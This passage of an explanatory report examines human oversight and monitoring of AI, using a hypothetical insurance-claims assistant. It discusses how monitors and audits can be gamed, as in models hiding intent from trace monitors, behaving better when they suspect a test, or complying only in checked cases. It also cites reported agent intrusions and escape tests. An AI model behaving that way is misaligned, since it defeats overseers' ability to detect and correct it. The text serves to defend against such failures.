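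The people who set rules received 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 for those asked to approve every action. But 60% of the overreach went ahead under the rules, against 40% in the other group, a difference of 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rule-setters had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved 67% of the overreach that came back to them. That rate isn't fully comparable with the other group's 40%, since "never" rules had already removed some actions.

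Yan assigned the later recruits only to the group with rules, so assignment was not fully random. Some of the overreach may also have been welcome, since at least 84% of each group approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Still, participants in all three groups felt highly in control, so feeling in control is not a good sign that oversight works.

The insurer could easily reproduce this problem by asking handlers to confirm every refusal. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when cases become more complex. They warn that recording this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may change their behavior just to improve their numbers. A handler who knows that the company times reviews can leave a claim open without reading it. Planted errors are harder to game than review times.

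Habitual approval can also affect the system. If developers treat each approval as a success and train on it, the assistant may learn to write drafts that tired people accept. Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop but don't measure it, though OpenAI's trouble with thumbs-up ratings makes it plausible.

### Whether people and AI do better together

A person working with an AI system usually does better than a person alone, but often worse than whichever of the two does better alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls the first result augmentation and uses "synergy" only for combinations that beat both the person and the AI. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments and found augmentation but, on average, no synergy.

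*Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises evidence that combinations of a person and an AI lost accuracy in decision tasks and gained in content-creation tasks. The combinations did better than either partner alone when the person was initially better than the AI, and typically worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated successor that updates itself, repeats the analysis with far more data. It reports results as g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations.

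| Comparison | 2024 meta-analysis | *AutoAnalysis*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61) |
| Person with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 (95% interval −0.52 to −0.18) |

If scores are normally distributed, a g of 0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. The second row doesn't show that combinations have become worse since 2024, because the new interval includes the old value. That row also uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, those that tested the AI on its own. Results differed widely between experiments, so neither average predicts how well a particular office will do.

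The reason for such losses is easy to see at the insurer. Reviewers correct some wrong decisions and spoil some right ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if

share of errors corrected × e > share of right decisions spoiled × (1 − e)

where e is the assistant's error rate. In 1,000 ordinary claims, 20 decisions are wrong. Reviewers who correct 60% of those and spoil 1% of the rest leave about 18 errors. If they spoil 2%, they leave about 28, and the company would have done better without them. But in 1,000 flood claims, where 200 decisions are wrong, the same reviewers would leave only 96. Signals that direct people to the right claims therefore matter as much as the people's skill.

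Gaube and colleagues treat synergy as the most demanding form of effective oversight. The less demanding forms are taking over when the system fails and detecting its errors. The count above gives every error the same weight, but a reviewer who adds a few small mistakes and stops the worst refusals could still be worth having.

### What overseers did with new interfaces

People who know a job well tend to keep doing it themselves when asked to oversee an AI doing it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops with 12 computer scientists and psychologists with grading experience. Each had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading every answer and comparing the result with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and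 some said they felt useless.

On reflection, they preferred to check a selection. Some would check answers given no points or full points, where they expected the AI to be weakest. Others would check students who had narrowly failed, and still others whatever was quick or fun. The choice determines which errors they find. Someone who checks only narrow failures will find grades that are too low but miss grades that are too high, just as appeals to the insurer reveal wrongful refusals but hardly any wrongful payments.

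Participants wanted to understand their role and the AI's abilities, contribute something meaningful, and have contact with colleagues. They designed interfaces on paper to meet these needs. Two groups left out the accept or reject button for each answer because it encourages people to grade everything. The designs also included confidence scores, filters and a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers. One group gave the AI a human name and appearance, which Faas and colleagues warn might increase bias. Nobody tested whether these designs helped people find more errors.

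The 2026 study followed eight university tutors for three months. Besides their teaching, they reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant, and each gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. They found the work repetitive and could not tell whether it had any effect. From week 9, the researchers changed six things:

| Change | What the tutors did or said |
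|---|---|
| A filter for choosing conversations | Used it to concentrate on the more interesting ones |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Shared odd or funny cases and felt part of a community |
| Comments on their feedback | Valued them but wanted them sooner and more often |
| A way to save conversations for later | Used it to discuss difficult cases with colleagues |
| Messages to students | Used them for direct help, though one tutor addressed corrections to the AI |
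| One revision of the assistant's instructions, based on their feedback | Saw more purpose in the work but still doubted that their feedback mattered |

Seven of the eight then rated their mastery of the task higher, and the eighth gave the same rating as before. They used the new interface for only about three weeks, and the study measured their experience of the work rather than the errors they caught. The filter could distort what overseers find, because interesting conversations are not a random sample. If the insurer gave handlers such a filter, it would still need its random audit.

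The tutors also noticed that their feedback was inconsistent from one tutor to another and asked for a common standard. The interface could help them compare opinions, but the teaching team had to decide what the assistant should do, just as the insurer's management has to decide what counts as reasonable proof after a flood.

### Reciprocal human–machine learning

Some researchers think overseers should learn along with the system they oversee. *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* (Te'eni et al., 2023) presents a method for this. A person and a model classify text messages, exchange feedback, and each learn from it before the next round. At the insurer, a handler might tell the assistant that a hospital stay excuses a late claim. The assistant might then show her two earlier cases in which she decided otherwise, and she would have to clarify her rule.

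Te'eni and colleagues developed the Fusion system in two case studies, in which experts and models learned to classify messages from online forums about drug trafficking and hacking. They then ran two experiments that tracked what both the people and the machine learned over eight rounds. In the *Control AI by design* framework, this reciprocal learning belongs to the adaptive mode.

The objection is that classifying messages is a narrow task. An expert can read a message and correct its label at once, so every round provides feedback. An overseer who reads an alarm or a confidence figure may wait months to learn whether she read it correctly, and the errors she is looking for are rare. This limit remains in the same group's later work, as *A hybrid mixed methods design of qualitative enhancement and reciprocal feedback loop*, by Silverman, Te'eni and colleagues, also deals with text classification.

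Another reason for continued learning is that the meaning of a signal can change. If an update rescales the assistant's confidence, a handler who has learned that 0.96 is safe must learn a new limit. Skills can also fade. Mitchell and colleagues recall Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which people lose practice as automation improves and are then least prepared when it fails. They recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI.

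Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt on their own, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Search engines and agents do differ in this way, but some of the evidence they cite for lost skill comes from tasks unlike overseeing an agent. One study, for example, measured brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

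The tutoring study's results fit the idea that overseers learn more from feedback than from time spent. Between the fifth and ninth weeks, only one of the eight tutors reported a growing sense of mastery, and some reported less. Their ratings rose after changes that included comments on their work and a visible effect on the assistant. With eight people and several changes at once, we can't tell which change mattered.

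Some tutors enjoyed the task because the assistant's conversations taught them something, but Faas and colleagues caution that learning from the system can make an overseer's judgement depend on the system she is supposed to judge. If the handlers and the assistant learn from each other, they will agree more often even when both are wrong. The insurer should therefore test both on audited claims that neither has seen, using answers from an expert who took no part in the exchange.

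The company could test whether feedback helps in the same way. For two months, a randomly chosen half of the handlers would learn each week which planted errors they had missed and which correct decisions they had wrongly changed. If they then caught more errors than the other half without wrongly changing more correct decisions, the company would have evidence that feedback helps from its own work rather than from online forums.

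## Can monitoring be relied on? The argument and its objections

Suppose the claims manager wants to let the assistant keep deciding most claims on its own, on the grounds that monitoring will show when something goes wrong. Her argument needs four premises:

1. A harmful deviation leaves a trace in at least one signal that somebody collects.
2. The trace stays trustworthy when developers train or test the system.
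3. The trace reaches someone who can act while action still helps.
4. If a monitor fails, somebody notices.

If all four premises hold, the people who oversee the assistant know enough to intervene when they should, though they may still overlook or ignore what they know. A strong premise can't make up for a weak one. If each premise holds for 90% of the harmful deviations for which the earlier premises held, monitoring works for 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of all harmful deviations. Davies and Bearman describe the monitoring of reasoning traces as a similar chain, with five conditions. When several indicators signal trouble at once, the earliest premise affected is where monitoring first failed.

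### Harm leaves a trace

An expert who reopens the file on a wrongful refusal can usually find the mistake, even when every automatic signal looks normal. For example, the new law on slow leaks raised the audited error rate without changing the claims or the assistant's confidence.

The trace only helps if somebody decided beforehand to collect the right signal. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, is a procedure for finding out what to collect. At the insurer it would have four steps:

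1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that can lead to them. One loss is a family that can't repair its roof because the insurer refused a valid claim. The hazard is an assistant that refuses valid claims without anyone knowing.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who controls what, through which actions, and what feedback they get.
3. Ask how each action could be unsafe. The manager could fail to suspend automatic refusals when she should, suspend them needlessly, suspend them too late, or lift the suspension too early.
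4. Ask what could lead her to do so. For example, her feedback could be missing, wrong or late.

Barrett and colleagues analyze a hypothetical case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read the chats of suspected terrorists and report planned bombings to a human officer. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified threat. The people who control the system get feedback by reading samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations, and by comparing the agent's flags with what they learn about bomb threats from other sources. Without the unflagged sample, they would learn of a threat the agent had missed only if another source revealed it.

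Both sources can fail. In one scenario, the controllers miscalculate the agent's error rate from their samples and adjust the agent wrongly. In a more troubling one, the agent can predict which conversations people will check and follows its instructions only in those, so the samples make it look more reliable than it is. These scenarios are hypothetical, so they don't show how likely either failure is.

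Random samples also miss rare harms. Suppose a fault makes the assistant wrongly refuse five claims a day. The audit covers 500 of 10,000 claims, so each claim has a 5% chance of being in it. The chance that the audit includes at least one of the five is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

on any one day and 83% over a week. Even then, it would be one error among about ten a day, and nobody might recognise it as a new problem. A single disastrous decision has only a 5% chance of appearing in the audit at all. The insurer therefore needs a check on every case for harms it can't accept even once, such as its rule against refusing claims above $20,000.

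A careful hazard analysis makes it more likely that somebody is collecting the signal that matters. But Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that no such technique is guaranteed to find every hazard, and they did not compare STPA with other methods. The premise is therefore stronger for kinds of harm that somebody has anticipated. For unanticipated kinds, the insurer depends on audits of random cases and on outside information such as complaints.

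### The trace stays trustworthy

A signal can stay accurate for years if nobody uses it to reward or select anything. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Using a signal to choose between versions of an assistant is enough to distort the chosen version's result. Suppose the developers build 20 versions, each with a true error rate of 2%, and test each on 500 claims. The average version makes ten errors, but the luckiest will typically make only four or five. If the developers adopt that version and report its test result, the error rate will seem to have fallen to 1% or less. A fresh audit of 500 claims will find about ten errors again.

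Training has a stronger effect, because it reinforces whatever raises the reward. Suppose the monitor catches 160 of the assistant's 200 daily errors, and the developers reward the assistant for getting fewer flags. After training, the monitor catches only 80 errors a day. The assistant may now make 100 errors, of which the monitor still catches 80%, or it may still make 200, but in a form that the monitor catches only 40% of the time. Both cases produce the same number of flags, but developers can tell them apart with an audit that wasn't used in training.

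The same applies to reasoning traces. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in a trace puts pressure on a model to hide bad intentions instead of changing its behaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, they recommend withholding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that score its work during training. The model then gets no direct reward for reasoning that looks innocent.

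Developers can break this rule by accident. OpenAI found that it had given graders the reasoning during some of its recent models' training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's evidence that this did not make the models harder to monitor, and mostly agrees with the company's analysis. That is reassuring about those training runs, but it doesn't show that stronger or longer training pressure on the reasoning would be harmless.

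Even when graders can't see the trace, developers can still train against the monitor indirectly. If they keep adjusting the training until the monitor's alarms stop, they select for models that don't trigger it, whether or not the models behave better. The insurer should therefore keep at least one signal, such as the random audit, out of both the training and the choice between model versions.

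A related problem is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test than it does in use. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to reason about rules against covert action before acting. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and further experiments indicated that this awareness made covert actions rarer. The researchers could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

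A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the assistant must contact a customer before refusing a claim for missing documents. It skips this step in 0.5% of cases when it suspects a test and in 3% when it doesn't. It suspects a test in 70% of tests and in 10% of real cases, a gap similar to the one in OpenAI's study of six models:

rate in tests = 0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 3% = 1.25%

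rate in use = 0.1 × 0.5% + 0.9 × 3% = 2.75%

The test results would make the problem look less than half as common as it is.

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI tells developers in its guidelines to track whether models recognise tests and to set specific blocking thresholds. A model's suspicion that it is being tested often shows up only in its reasoning trace, so this safeguard relies on a signal that itself needs protection. A model could also stop mentioning its suspicions while still having them. For many purposes, the insurer can more simply audit real decisions, drawing the sample only after the assistant has made them so that nothing marks a claim as a test at the time. This works for mistakes that the insurer can still correct afterwards.

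### The trace arrives in time

Many harms develop slowly enough for someone to stop them, and an organisation can slow some of the faster ones, for example by requiring a two-week wait before any refusal takes effect. In the replay of the Hugging Face attack that Business Today described, the alert left more than a day to act.

Other harms happen faster than people can react. Barrett and colleagues point out that an AI system may process information and act much faster than its human controllers. People who can't react in time have to predict what the system will do, and their predictions about a complex system may be poor. More information can make this worse by overloading them. Responding also takes time. In the chat-monitoring example, terrorists start using new coded language, and the agent misses their threats while an update waits for testing and approval.

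Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, its teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Together the two steps could take an hour, in which an agent that acts every two seconds would take 1,800 actions. That hour doesn't include the time before the monitoring detects the problem.

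How much an hour matters depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. The condition is

total delay < time until the harm becomes irreversible

On the day of the flood, the assistant gets 300 flood claims wrong, or about 12 an hour. An audit the next day finds the problem only after all 300 decisions have been made. That is early enough to correct the wrongful refusals if they take effect two weeks later. But even a warning one minute after a wrongful payment may come too late, because the money has left the account.

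An automatic stop can remove the slowest part of the delay, the wait for a person to respond. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that under OpenAI's guidelines a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time.

Constant monitoring takes computing power, and automatic stops can interrupt useful work when an alarm is false. Help Net Security gives an estimate that OpenAI's monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If each of the insurer's 490 daily false alarms shut down the whole assistant, it would hardly ever run. Holding back only the claim that caused the alarm would disrupt little work, so the insurer could do this automatically for payments and let the manager decide whether to suspend the assistant.

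She may hesitate to switch the system off even when the warning comes early. Barrett and colleagues describe organisations that see the need to do this but depend on the system too much to go through with it. The insurer can prepare by keeping enough trained handlers to take over at least one type of claim at short notice.

### Somebody notices when a monitor fails

A day without alarms can mean that the assistant made no mistakes or that the monitor wasn't working, perhaps because it wasn't even running. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its monitoring of reasoning traces would probably have caught the agents' activity in the Hugging Face attack if it had been running. Barrett and colleagues warn that after a quiet period, organisations may relax their safeguards when they have only been lucky.

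One way to check a monitor is to plant known faults. Suppose someone at the insurer adds five invented wrongful refusals an hour to the cases that the monitor reads, and removes them again before any letter goes out. A monitor that normally catches 80% of such errors will miss all five with a probability of

0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03%

If none of the five raises an alarm, the monitor has almost certainly broken down.

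A gradual decline takes more planted faults to detect. A monitor that catches 80% of planted faults will usually flag between 72 and 88 out of 100, so a drop to 60% would be obvious, but a drop to 75% could easily pass for chance. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 5% of planted faults, the insurer would have to plant at least 59 and see the monitor catch every one.

OpenAI tests its containment in a similar way. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it describes having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from.

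People can plant only faults they have thought of. Before the flood, nobody at the insurer would have invented 300 badly handled flood claims. If developers keep improving the monitor against the same planted faults, it may get better at detecting only those faults, so Goodhart's law applies to the monitor too. The insurer should therefore write new faults regularly and keep some hidden from the developers.

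People also need to check a random sample of the decisions the monitor let through. If it catches 160 of the 200 daily errors and raises 490 false alarms, it passes 9,350 decisions, including 40 errors. An expert who re-examines 1,000 of those decisions will find only about four errors. This is slow and expensive, but it may reveal kinds of error that nobody knew to plant.

### Monitors that miss the same errors

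A second monitor can catch what the first one misses. How much it helps depends on whether the two tend to miss the same errors:

share both miss = share the first misses × share of those the second also misses

| Second monitor | Calculation | Errors both miss, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 20%, independently of the first | 20% × 20% = 4% | 8 |
| Misses 20%, and shares half of the first monitor's misses | 20% × 50% = 10% | 20 |
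| Misses 40%, independently of the first | 20% × 40% = 8% | 16 |

The first monitor misses 20% in every row. A mediocre second monitor that fails for different reasons can therefore be more useful than a good one that tends to miss the same cases as the first.

Monitors are likely to miss the same errors if they come from the same family of models, were trained on the same data or read the same summaries. In the flood, two monitors that both mistook flood damage for damage from a burst pipe would fail on the same claims. A customer's appeal does not depend on either monitor.

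Overlapping misses are also hard to see in the monitors' own results. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then catching a second batch and counting how many carry a mark. The same method gives an estimate of all errors, including those that both monitors missed:

estimated errors = caught by the first × caught by the second / caught by both

Suppose each monitor catches 160 of the 200 errors. If they are independent, they catch 128 in common, and the formula correctly gives 160 × 160 / 128 = 200. If they share half their misses, they catch 140 in common, and the estimate falls to about 183. Together the two monitors have found 180 errors, so their close agreement would lead the manager to conclude that only three escaped, when 20 did. To measure the overlap directly, she can plant the same faults for both monitors and count how many both miss.

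Outsiders are another independent source of information. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Its monitoring may not have missed them all, since, according to Reuters, OpenAI officials already knew that the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki but chose not to disclose it. Outside reports can therefore reveal incidents that a company didn't disclose as well as those it failed to notice.

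OpenAI has since agreed to let outsiders examine its safeguards from within. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes November 2026 agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will carry out two assessments of alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. These evaluators can see far more than an outsider who finds an incident by chance, but they rely on OpenAI for access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's pledge to give them the same access as employees. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

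### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case puts such an argument in writing and ties each step to evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used them before. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them to developers of the most advanced AI, who should be able to explain why they consider their systems safe enough to develop or deploy.

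"Our monitor catches 80% of errors" is a test result and doesn't show that the assistant is safe enough. A safety case for the insurer's monitoring needs a specific claim, such as: "If wrongful refusals double from 50 to 100 a day, we will find out within a week and correct them before they take effect." Suppose auditors check 200 randomly chosen refusals a day. A week's sample of 1,400 would normally contain about 58 wrongful refusals, but about 117 after a doubling, which is far more than chance could explain. The company would still have to support each premise:

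| Premise | Evidence the insurer would need | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm leaves a trace | Auditors find most planted wrongful refusals from the file alone | Customers explain important facts by phone, and nobody records the calls |
| The trace stays trustworthy | Developers never train on audit results, and auditors draw the sample after the decisions | A developer uses the audited claims to choose between two versions |
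| The trace arrives in time | In a drill, staff find and reverse test refusals within the two-week wait | The company shortens the wait to three days |
| Somebody notices a failed monitor | A second expert rechecks some of the refusals that the auditors approved | Both experts learned the same wrong rule from the same manual |

The last column matters because a safety case can become outdated. If the company shortened the wait, the rest of the evidence would stay the same, but the conclusion would no longer follow from it.

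OpenAI argued in its September guidelines that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", since new and unexpected complexity at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI has begun to introduce a procedure in which a member of another team writes a dissent report identifying flaws in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the evidence. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company has to start a prepared plan for pausing every affected run.

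The dissent report is a sensible addition, because people who want to start a training run have a reason to find their own argument convincing. But the author of the report, the training team and the senior leaders all work for the same company, and may share assumptions much as two related monitors do. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning and not the use of a finished model, as The Indian Express notes, so the insurer could not use them to judge whether its assistant is safe to use on claims.

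According to thezvi, Apollo's assessment for OpenAI will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The evidence for the third claim depends on the fourth, because if the reasoning were not detectable, a record showing no attempts would be much weaker evidence that there had been none.

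A safety case doesn't have to show that monitoring is enough by itself. OpenAI combines it with alignment training, sandboxes and other safeguards, so that when one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. The case then has to show that the safeguards don't fail together. At the insurer, the two-week wait and the audit both protect customers from wrongful refusals. If auditors don't know about the law on slow leaks, nobody will reverse a wrongful refusal during the wait, and both protections will fail.

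The argument for relying on monitoring can also weaken as models become more capable. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that companies should prove their safeguards adequate whenever their models are about to pass a set capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on how well people can monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and on other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, and outsiders can't verify the company's figures. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.
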